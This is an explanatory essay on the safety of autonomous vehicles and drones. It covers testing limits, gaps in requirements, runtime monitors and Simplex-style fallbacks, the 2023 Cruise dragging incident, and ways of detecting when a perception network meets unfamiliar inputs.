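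Developers can also choose test situations by replaying past accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the car avoids many fatal mistakes that people make. But replaying human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only the car would make, because those mistakes don't appear in the records.

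Formal proof is the most ambitious alternative. Engineers prove mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation their model allows, rather than testing a sample of situations. They might prove, for example, that a car always stops before an obstacle if its sensors reach far enough ahead. At 25 miles per hour, with half a second to react and brakes that slow it by 6 metres per second every second, the car needs 16 metres to stop. On a slippery road that halves the braking, it needs about 26. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the brakes is now false, so the car may hit the obstacle. Proof can remove whole classes of software error, which is a strong reason to use it, but its assumptions can still fail, so somebody has to check them on the road.

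An operator can also narrow the operational design domain so that the system meets fewer unexpected situations, which sometimes removes a risk completely. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an article on the car enthusiasts' site AutoSpies about two recall filings, reports that Waymo cars were involved in eleven incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026. None caused a collision or injury. Waymo stopped all freeway trips until it could correct the software, so its cars could not enter closed freeway lanes in the meantime.

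Waymo learned from incidents in service that it had to narrow the domain in which its vehicles operate. Even in a small domain, unexpected things can appear if the public can enter it. The Tolleson crane, for example, stood on an approved route in an approved area. Restricting the domain would fully succeed only if the operator could keep out everything unexpected, as a mine or warehouse nearly can, but then the machine would no longer be working among the public.

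### Requirements have gaps

Testers check a system against its requirements, so a system can pass every test and still cause a harm that no requirement covers. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) describes a hypothetical car that has fewer collisions than a human driver but always hits the smaller pedestrian when it cannot avoid a collision. The car would satisfy a requirement to reduce collisions, but many people would still refuse to have it on their street. The paper also describes driverless cars that all pick the same route and cause a traffic jam, although no single car would gain by changing its route.

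The second Waymo recall in the AutoSpies account may be a real example of an incomplete requirement. On 8 May 2026 an officer directing traffic signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. A requirement to obey an officer's signals is incomplete unless it specifies that the order still holds when the officer is out of sight, which human drivers take for granted. The account does not establish whether Waymo omitted this condition or included it but failed to implement it.

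Some gaps concern what counts as harm. Official death rates leave out animals, but people mind a great deal when a car kills a pet. The Los Angeles Times reports that Elon Musk said Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. because pets are hard to see at night. Similarly, residents of College Station complained about drone noise, which rules about collisions don't cover.

An operator should consult residents and write more requirements, which could close many of these gaps. Some would remain, because people often discover what bothers them only after living with a machine for some time, and because many goals are hard to state exactly. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on testing AI systems that act in many steps, gives the example of a system that must "escalate appropriately", where the right behaviour depends on the context.

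Good requirements can also conflict. Braking more readily protects pedestrians but surprises the drivers behind. In Denver in August 2026, a Waymo stopped for a pedestrian waiting to cross, according to the company, and a human driver set off a chain collision behind it. Two drivers complained that the Waymo had stopped for no apparent reason. Police cited the driver who set off the collision for following too closely, according to Westword, and state law requires cars to yield at such junctions. Waymo seems to have balanced the two requirements fairly well, since Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended its cars 40% less often than they rear-ended cars driven by humans.

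### An approval goes out of date

The examples of drift in the previous section largely establish the fourth premise. An operator could control one source of drift by freezing the software and seeking a new approval for every change, but cranes, worn sensors and pedestrians who learn to step out in front of the cars would remain. Waiting for approval would also delay repairs. According to AutoSpies, Waymo began sending out its correction for hand signals in mid-September and finished in early November. A long approval for each update would have kept cars with the fault on the road for longer.

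The standard of comparison also moves, so a car that matched the average driver when it was approved could later fall behind without changing. The US death rate was 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024. By the rule of three, a car would need 252 million miles without a death to show that it matched that rate. The rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles. That projection covers only one quarter, and a separate series, in the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, has a higher rate of 1.12 for the first six months.

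Researchers have studied this premise less than the others. Only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified deal mainly with whether a system's test results stay valid over time, while 105 deal with its behaviour. The survey covers AI agents in general and counts papers without judging their quality.

### What the four premises prove

Together, the premises show that some risk will remain after any practical amount of testing and design, and that part of it can be discovered only in operation. They do not show how large the remaining risk is. Waymo's injury record suggests that it can be well below the risk from human drivers, but it could be far higher in a poorly designed system.

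Monitoring may not find the remaining risk in time either. The rule of three applies in service just as it does in testing, so an operator who waits for deaths will learn slowly. Operators therefore look for warning signs that occur more often than deaths. For the same reason, Kalra and Paddock thought that some uncertainty would persist even with better testing methods.

This argument applies only to the risk that remains after an operator has done what it reasonably can before deployment, so it does not justify skipping design measures. If a week of simulation or a second sensor would have revealed a fault, the operator cannot excuse an injury by saying that some faults appear only in service.

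### Monitoring and the order of safety controls

Safety engineers commonly object to relying on monitoring because it is one of the weaker ways to deal with a hazard. The US Department of Defense's safety standard MIL-STD-882E (2012) gives a typical order of preference: eliminating the hazard, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding a safety device, adding a warning, and finally relying on procedures and training.

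A drone's propellers are a danger to someone in a customer's yard. Delivering to a locked rooftop instead would eliminate that danger. Dropping the package from 13 feet, so that the drone never lands in the yard, is a design change. An automatic abort when someone comes within 5 metres is a safety device, an alert to a remote supervisor is a warning, and asking customers to stay indoors is a procedure. Each measure depends more than the one before it on something working, or someone acting, at the right moment.

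The objection is correct about known hazards. If an operator knows that rain confuses a sensor, it should fix or replace the sensor before relying on an alarm. For each alarm, the safety case should explain why nothing higher on the list was practicable. But the list only ranks ways to treat a known hazard and doesn't cover how to find one, and much of the value of monitoring is in finding hazards. Waymo suspended freeway trips because of incidents on freeways, which is elimination, the best option on the list.

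Monitoring also covers several levels of the order. A runtime monitor that makes a drone climb away is a safety device, while one that only displays an alert is a warning. Calling both "monitoring" can make the warning look like a stronger control than it is.

### Learning on people who did not agree

The ethical objection is that if some dangers can be found only in service, operators are using the public as a test group without its permission. Matthew Raifman, who studies driverless cars at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that his state was "taking on a lot of that trial and error".

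Operators usually answer that delaying release would lead to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study whose modelling found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Human drivers also endanger people who never agreed to the risk. This is a serious argument, but it requires evidence that the cars are already safer, and only limited evidence of that can exist on launch day. The argument is stronger now than it was before the first million driverless miles.

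Menon and Alexander say that if a new system moves risk from some people to others, its makers must explicitly justify the transfer, even when overall risk falls. They would allow a temporary increase in risk to achieve a long-term reduction only with an explicit justification in the safety case, and only as an adjustment to other ways of balancing risks.

Operating data can at least show whether a system has shifted risk onto people nearby. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected of human drivers over the same distance, and 9 that injured a cyclist, compared with about 65. These comparisons are the company's own, although it publishes the underlying data. They suggest that people outside the car have shared in the benefit. No comparable figures exist for people who live under drone routes, who also gain less from the service.

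Operators can't ask every passer-by for consent, so the practical protection is to limit how many people face a risk before there is evidence about it. By the rule of three, the true rate of serious injury after 10,000 deliveries without one could still be as high as roughly 3 in 10,000. At that rate, another 10,000 deliveries would injure about three people, while expanding at once to another million would injure about 300. For a similar reason, Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies before widespread use and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

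## Safety limits checked during operation, and what happens when one is crossed

Traffic engineers used runtime monitors decades before driverless taxis existed. The cabinet beside an American junction contains a controller, which decides when each light changes, and a separate unit that checks for dangerous combinations of lights. Engineers call this unit a conflict monitor or, in newer cabinets, a malfunction management unit. It measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it checks the controller's output and not just its program.

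A traffic signal's conflict monitor has a card that lists which movements may have a green light at the same time. For example, northbound and southbound traffic may go together, but northbound and eastbound may not. If two conflicting movements both get a green, the monitor disconnects the controller from the lamps and a simple flasher takes over. The lights then flash until a technician finds the fault and resets the monitor.

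NEMA TS 2, the American equipment standard, requires the unit to ignore conflicts shorter than 200 milliseconds and to act on any that last 450 milliseconds. The lower limit prevents false alarms from brief electrical overlaps as the lights change, and the upper limit restricts how long the danger lasts. In 450 milliseconds, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 6 metres, and a driver waiting at the line has barely begun to react to the green.

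The unit doesn't need a model of traffic, so a city can replace fixed signal timings with adaptive software and keep the same card, as long as the same movements conflict.

### A simple check on a complex controller

The conflict monitor is an early form of what engineers now call runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted component can overrule a complex one. The best-known general design is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It runs as a loop, many times a second:

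1. The complex controller proposes an action, such as holding the present speed. This controller may be machine-learned software that nobody can fully verify.
2. The monitor predicts the result of the action and compares it with a safety limit.
3. If the result is within the limit, the switch passes the action on to the motors or brakes.
4. If it is not, the switch hands control to the fallback, a much simpler controller that engineers have verified thoroughly.
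5. When the danger has passed, the switch returns control to the complex controller or waits for a person to do so.

The standards body ASTM International describes the same arrangement for unmanned aircraft in F3269. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues note in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems* that the standard also covers whether the monitors and fallbacks together deal with every critical task. The standard doesn't specify how to build a monitor.

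The main attraction is that engineers can argue the system is safe without having to understand the complex controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that engineers don't have to verify the safety mechanism again each time the complex controller changes. This would help a driverless taxi operator that updates its driving software often. But they also say that engineers still need some confidence in the complex controller. The more often it makes mistakes, the more often people's safety depends on the fallback alone.

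The complex controller can also be a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor radioed him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force had begun installing less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

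### Switching while the fallback can still succeed

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not yet broken the rule against collisions, but braking can no longer prevent one. A monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback could still keep the car within the rule, not just whether the rule has been broken.

For a car with speed $v$, distance to the obstacle $d$ and braking deceleration $a$, the fallback can succeed as long as

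$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car travelling at 25 miles per hour (11.2 metres per second) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 10.4 metres to stop, assuming the brakes work instantly. Suppose the monitor runs every tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.1 metres. The car is 12 metres from a parked lorry, and its driving software proposes to hold its speed. That would leave the car 10.9 metres away, which is enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. A tenth of a second later the software makes the same proposal, which would leave the car 9.8 metres away, too close to stop in time. The monitor rejects the proposal and the car brakes at once, stopping half a metre short of the lorry.

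*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses this kind of one-step prediction. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut of adding a margin equal to the greatest possible change in one time step. In the lorry example, that means braking whenever the distance is below 11.5 metres, and the car brakes at the same moment.

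Both methods depend on knowing what the fallback can do. If a wet road halves the braking but the monitor is still set for a dry one, the car will start braking at 10.9 metres and hit the lorry at about 17 miles per hour. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that any switching rule is limited by how well the fallback is known. An operator could assume a wet road at all times, but then the car would often brake hard unnecessarily.

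Needless interventions can lead people to disable a safety system. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. To decide how late the system could act, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From these tests, they set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would still clear the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so a later intervention would not feel like a nuisance.

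This ranking suits a pilot who can take over. Nobody can take over in a driverless taxi, so a missed danger is worse, although needless hard braking still endangers the drivers behind. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that is gentler than a switch because it changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires. The car might slow slightly a second early and avoid an emergency stop. This method needs more computation and a good mathematical model of the vehicle.

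The switch also needs a rule for giving control back. If it gives control back as soon as the car is within the limit again, the car may brake, speed up and brake again several times a second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking* requires the fallback to stay in control until the vehicle is stable. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, while a conflict monitor waits for the technician.

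### Writing a limit and measuring the margin

"Climb away if someone comes near" is too vague for software to check, because it doesn't specify how near, how fast or how soon. Signal temporal logic is a notation for stating such limits exactly. The symbol $\square_{[a,b]}$ means "at every moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now", and $\lozenge_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment from $a$ to $b$ seconds from now". An invented limit for a delivery drone that is descending over a yard might be

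$$\square_{[0,4]}\big(d < 5 \;\rightarrow\; \lozenge_{[0,2]}\; v \ge 1\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest person in metres and $v$ is the drone's climb rate in metres per second. In words, whenever a person is within 5 metres during these four seconds, the drone must reach a climb rate of at least 1 metre per second within the next two seconds.

The robustness value measures how comfortably the drone keeps the limit, or how badly it breaks it. Each comparison has a margin, which is $d-5$ for the distance and $v-1$ for the climb. The drone satisfies the limit at time $t$ if the person is far enough away or the climb comes in time, so the calculation takes the larger of the two margins. The limit applies at every moment, so the overall value is the smallest result:

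$$\rho(t)=\max\Big(d(t)-5,\; \max_{t\le s\le t+2} v(s)-1\Big),\qquad \rho=\min_{0\le t\le 4}\rho(t)$$

With one measurement a second, a short flight might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ (m) | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Climb rate $v$ (m/s) | −1.4 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| $\rho(t)$ | 3 | 1 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 | | |

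At second 2 a person is 4 metres away, so the distance margin is −1. The fastest climb between seconds 2 and 4 is 0.6 metres per second, so the climb margin is −0.4. The larger of the two margins is −0.4. This is the lowest value in the row, so $\rho=-0.4$.

The negative sign means that the drone broke the limit, and the size means that it was 0.4 metres per second short of the required speed. If it had reached 1.2 metres per second by second 4, $\rho$ would have been 0.2, a narrow pass. The number is neither a probability nor a measure of harm. The calculation also mixes units, since the 3 at second 0 is in metres and the −0.4 is in metres per second. Engineers usually rescale the margins before comparing them.

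The monitor cannot calculate the value for second 2 until second 4, because the drone has two seconds to respond. A limit with a deadline can therefore confirm that a fallback worked, but it is too slow to trigger one. The trigger in this example has to be the person coming within 5 metres.

A falling robustness value, or margin, can give a warning before anything goes wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot's margin falls from 0.082 to 0.035, 0.006 and finally −0.019. A monitor that reported only pass or fail would have raised no alarm until the last step. Schirmer and colleagues describe work at Toyota that uses the robustness value before deployment. Engineers vary a simulation, for example by changing a car's cruising speed, in whichever direction lowers the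 value until they find a failure.

### Monitors on research and cargo drones

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Saarland University have built monitors for DLR's ARTIS research aircraft, using a specialised language for writing limits. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2017) covers about a year of this work. The researchers interviewed the engineers responsible for each component and turned their answers into checks. One check compared the distance between successive GPS positions with the distance implied by the aircraft's speed, and reported a jump if the GPS distance was more than a metre longer. Others looked for invalid changes of flight mode and landings that took longer than 20 seconds.

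The software checked logs of simulated flights of up to 15 minutes within seconds, using less than 1.5 megabytes of memory. On a test rig with a real flight computer, it barely affected the timing of the other software. But Adolf and colleagues call writing such limits "extremely difficult and expensive", although they thought easier debugging and clearer documentation made it worthwhile.

The next version ran on its own chip, separate from the flight computer, so a fault in the monitor could not slow the flight software. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) tested it for superARTIS, an unmanned helicopter, by replaying recorded data. In one recording, the monitor detected all twelve times the helicopter crossed its geofence, the virtual boundary of the area where it may fly. In another, people had pushed an aircraft by hand around an enclosed yard,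 where reflected signals caused GPS speed errors of up to 1.5 metres per second. The monitor raised 113 alarms about the GPS alone and 36 more because GPS readings disagreed with those from the motion sensors. Each of the three sets of checks needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 2.1 watts.

Those results show that the monitor was sensitive and needed few resources, but they don't show that it would prevent accidents. It could not influence the aircraft, because the flights had already happened. Many of the 113 alarms shared a cause, such as too few satellites in view, so an aircraft that landed at every alarm would be of little use. The geofence check also reported each crossing only after the helicopter had left the permitted area.

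A later project with Volocopter, a German maker of electric aircraft, dealt with that last weakness by estimating how soon the aircraft would reach the fence. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes three years of work, including test flights of a cargo drone that can carry 200 kilograms. One check raised an alarm if the remote control system lost its main controller and did not switch to the backup within 200 milliseconds. Another compared the positions that nearby aircraft broadcast with those from a second sensor, because an attacker can fake the broadcasts.

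The team's main finding was that the limits stayed the same throughout development while the hardware and data formats kept changing, so they separated the limits from the code that supplies the data. In the test flight, the monitor only sent messages to the remote pilot's ground station, and the team described automatic fallbacks as a possible next step. They did not report how many faults the monitor found or how many false alarms it raised. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) still lists the DLR and Volocopter projects as the major case studies of this monitoring language.

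### The time budget

A fallback helps only if detection, decision and action all fit into the time before the harm:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} \le t_{\text{available}}$$

A drone that loses all power at height $h$ reaches the ground after $\sqrt{2h/g}$ seconds, ignoring drag, where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. From 66 metres, the height at which the first Pendleton drone shut down, the fall takes 3.7 seconds. Suppose the drone carries a parachute that takes 1.5 seconds to open. This opening time and the other times below are invented but plausible.

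| Step | On-board software decides | Remote supervisor decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm the loss of power | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Send the alarm to the console | none | 0.3 s |
| Choose a response | 0.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Send the command to the drone | none | 0.3 s |
| Open the parachute | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Total | 1.9 s | 5.4 s |

If on-board software triggers the parachute, it is open after the drone has fallen about 18 metres, which leaves 48 metres to slow down. A remote supervisor's command would arrive after the drone had hit the ground. Even a supervisor who understood the alarm and responded within one second would open the parachute only about 9 metres above the ground, with the drone falling at 33 metres per second. Better training or a clearer screen cannot make a supervisor fast enough, so the decision has to be automatic.

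On-board software also has limitations, because a falling drone can reach the ground before its parachute deploys. A parachute that needs 1.9 seconds to deploy is useless below about 18 metres, and an MK30 falling from its drop height of 13 feet (4 metres) would reach the ground in 0.9 seconds. At that height, the only way to protect people is to keep them out from under the drone, which is the purpose of the 5-metre rule.

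The time available to respond differs greatly for other systems. A moving driverless taxi may have a second or two before a collision, but once it has stopped somewhere safe, it can often wait minutes for a person to check its cameras. Designers can therefore automate the stop and let a remote operator decide what the taxi does next.

### Choosing a fallback

Each fallback aims for a safe state, and some machines have a good one. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car or a vertical-takeoff aircraft can stop, while a fixed-wing aeroplane has to keep flying and may circle instead.

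The safest response depends on where the vehicle is. A stopped car is usually less dangerous than one whose software is failing, but it can block a fire engine, and on a motorway or a railway crossing it creates a new danger. A car can use several fallbacks in order of severity. The test vehicles in *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) can switch from AI-based perception of the road to simpler geometric rules, and make an emergency stop if that is not enough. If the car still cannot resolve the problem, a person in a remote control centre takes responsibility, and returns it to the car only after confirming that the car can continue.

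A failing drone over a crowd has no safe option. Hovering uses up the battery, and landing may injure someone. A parachute slows the fall but drifts with the wind, so the operator can't control where the drone lands. The operator can best reduce this risk before take-off, by planning a route that avoids crowds and always has empty ground within reach.

Flashing signals prevent the controller from giving two drivers conflicting greens, but safety then depends on drivers and pedestrians working out who goes first. In the United States, a junction that flashes red in all directions works like an all-way stop. Some junctions instead flash yellow on the main road and red on the side road, so drivers on the main road need not stop. Pedestrian signals normally go dark in this mode, so a blind pedestrian who relies on an audible signal may have no cue to cross. A busy junction that flashes for hours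 could be more dangerous than one with a minor fault, so the fallback's safety depends partly on how quickly a technician arrives.

Fallbacks can also conflict. A drone that is about to leave its permitted area and hit a hillside may need to turn to stay in the area and climb to avoid the hill. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, which in this case might take the drone outside its permitted area. Others calculate one manoeuvre that stays within both limits. Hobbs and colleagues say that the combined design can find better solutions but costs much more to develop.

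### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was crossing Market Street in San Francisco. In the next lane, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal, threw her into the taxi's path and fled. The taxi braked too late to avoid her. Exponent, an engineering firm that later investigated the crash for Cruise, calculated that the taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

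The taxi stopped with the woman underneath. Its software had detected a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the side of the car. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over out of traffic after that kind of collision, so it drove about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the kerb, dragging her. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) put its speed at about 7 miles per hour, and Exponent calculated a peak of 7.7. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera, but the software did not identify or track her. She survived with severe injuries.

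Pulling over was a fallback, and the car carried it out much as its designers intended. They wanted it to stop at the kerb because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks other people and may be hit again. City officials had already complained about driverless cars that stopped in the way of firefighters. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and the software did not confirm this before the car moved.

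The design looks worse given how much time was available. Once the taxi had stopped, it did not have to move within seconds. It could have waited while a remote assistant looked through its cameras, which would have blocked a lane for a minute or two. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and officials learned of the dragging from another government agency. The DMV received the complete recording on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the whole video at the meeting. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in a report for Cruise published in January 2024, concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing the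 dragging clearly. It also concluded that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations across the country. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service that December.

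### What these monitors miss

A runtime monitor checks only the limits that somebody wrote. A traffic signal's conflict monitor, for example, will not react if the crossing phase is too short for someone who walks slowly. Cruise's cars had no effective rule against moving while a person might be underneath one. Adolf and colleagues found that failures often come more from the difficulty of writing complete requirements than from coding errors, so a monitor built from the same requirements will have the same gaps.

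Engineers can search for missing limits more systematically. Schirmer and colleagues suggest looking at five levels: single sensors, functions that combine sensors, the whole aircraft, the mission and the rules of the operation. At the level of the whole aircraft, for instance, a monitor can check that the aircraft starts to rise within three seconds of a command to climb. That check would reveal many faults, including some that nobody had predicted.

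A well-written limit can still fail if the sensor data is wrong. Suppose the car approaching the lorry has a range sensor that adds 5 metres to every distance, and both the driving software and the monitor use it. The monitor triggers braking when the sensor reads 10.9 metres, but the true distance is 5.9 metres. The car hits the lorry at about 16 miles per hour, even though the monitor's calculation was correct.

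A monitor can compare different sensors, test readings for plausibility and confirm that data keep arriving. Auto GCAS switches itself off when a system it depends on fails, because a wrong reading could make it roll the jet upside down and pull towards the ground. Switching off prevents that manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so losing the monitor should trigger the fallback. Traffic-signal conflict monitors work this way, and the junction's signals start flashing if the monitor loses power.

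The monitor and the fallback can also fail along with the system they protect. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the shared operating system can disable the protection too. Running the monitor on its own chip, as DLR did, solves that problem, but the monitor may still rely on data from the system it checks. DLR's monitor received its positions and sensor readings through the aircraft's own logging system. At Pendleton, a separate chip using the same faulty lidar readings would also have indicated that the drones had landed.

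## Detecting situations the system was not prepared for

Engineers can set a limit on height or braking distance because instruments can measure both, but nobody can write a comparable rule for deciding whether a patch of pixels is a pedestrian. Driverless taxis and many drones use neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to make that decision. A network can be wrong even when every sensor works perfectly, and a braking limit doesn't protect a person the software hasn't detected.

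### Why a network can be wrong and confident

A typical network gives each category $k$ a raw score $s_k$, then converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, even when the right answer is not among its categories. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network trained on street images with no category for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the network has to assign the dog's pixels to a wrong category.

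Confidence can even increase as an input gets stranger. Suppose the scores for road, car and person are 2, 1 and 0, which gives "road" a probability of 67%. An odd input that makes the same internal signals four times as strong would produce scores of 8, 4 and 0, raising the probability of "road" to 98%. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) explains that a network extends its learned patterns to unfamiliar inputs, where they may not apply.

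In testing, engineers compare the network's answers with labels added by hand, but nobody labels the images while a drone is descending over a yard. A second sensor can check some answers, such as the distance to an object, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that a simple laser sensor cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. Most monitors therefore measure something easier, such as how far an input differs from the training data or how much the network's answer varies.

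### Inputs, internal features and outputs

A monitor can check the input before the network processes it. One method uses an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on ordinary images and measure the average squared error over the $n$ pixels:

$$e(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of a pixel and $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstructed value. The error is usually small for images that resemble the training set and larger for images taken through a fogged or damaged lens. But averaging can hide a large error on a small object. A distant child who covers 160 pixels of a 1280 by 960 image makes up about 0.01% of it, so even a very poor reconstruction of the child barely changes $e(x)$.

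Another place to check is inside the network, which turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature list $z$ lies from the training average $\mu$, taking into account how the features normally vary together:

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records those joint variations. For example, if two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because a high value of one feature often occurs with a high value of the other, but almost never with a low one.

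A network's internal features can reveal problems that are not visible in its input or output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes images that look normal and produce a confident runway position, even though the internal features the network should use to estimate that position are missing. The paper proposes discarding these estimates.

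The third method compares outputs. Engineers train several networks separately, give them the same image and measure how much their answers differ:

$$V(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m(x)-\bar{p}(x)\big)^2$$

If five networks give the probability of a pedestrian as 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, the average is 0.58 and the variance $V$ is 0.13. If all five give 0.58, the average is the same but $V$ is zero, so the average alone does not distinguish the two cases. Running five networks takes about five times as much computing power as running one, and networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake.

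Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. Input checks detect obvious anomalies well but are weaker on subtle ones. Internal checks often need a lot of computing power, and output checks are affected by the same overconfidence they are meant to detect.

### Setting the threshold

Each method produces a score, and engineers have to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. They often choose a value that only 1% of ordinary inputs exceed. When a system uses several checks, their false alarms can add up. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) test runway images for unusual brightness, colour saturation, pixel variety and number of edges, and reject an image if any of the four is extreme. If each check rejects 1% of ordinary images, together they could reject up to 4%.

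Conformal calibration is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Engineers collect scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ from ordinary operation that the monitor did not use in training. For a new input with score $s$, they calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

and raise an alarm if $p\le\alpha$, the false-alarm rate they are willing to accept. With 999 calibration scores and $\alpha=0.01$, the alarm sounds when the new score is among the ten highest of the thousand. If the new input is ordinary, its score is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The guarantee doesn't cover missed detections. A useless score that ignores the image would also satisfy it.

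The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption. If an operator calibrates in summer and low winter sun raises most scores, the real false-alarm rate could be 10% while the documented rate is still 1%. Video also breaks it because each frame closely resembles the one before, so a single odd tarpaulin can set off a hundred alarms in a row. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) adds that scores can depend on one another when they come from overlapping stretches of data, and that a model that keeps adapting can make this worse.

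Some monitors give a warning when they detect that exchangeability has broken. While exchangeability holds, the values of $p$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a build-up of low values suggests that something has changed. However, *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows that the values can stay evenly spread after a drastic change, even when the scoring method makes full use of what the data looked like before. The absence of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

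Engineers can also adjust the threshold to match recent data, which keeps the false-alarm rate near its target. But a lens that slowly fogs over would then come to count as normal.

### Unusual, outside the domain, or wrong

People often treat three different conditions as one. An input may be unlike the training data (out-of-distribution), it may fall outside the operational design domain, or the network may get it wrong. Each can occur without the other two, as these invented cases for a drone that detects people show:

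| Situation | Unlike the training data | Outside the domain | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network detects a customer in an inflatable dinosaur costume | Yes | No | No |
| At 55 metres, above a 50-metre limit, the network detects a person correctly, and its training set included images from 60 metres | No | Yes | No |
| The network misses an ordinarily dressed adult in clear daylight | No | No | Yes |

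The first and third cases appear in an experiment in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). The network misclassified 6.3% of familiar images (the ordinary test photographs). When the researchers brightened the photographs by a factor of four, it still classified 37.9% correctly. The second case also occurs in practice. Dario and colleagues found that only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in a public runway dataset were inside the domain they had defined for the landing system. A network trained on the whole set would treat the images outside that domain as familiar.

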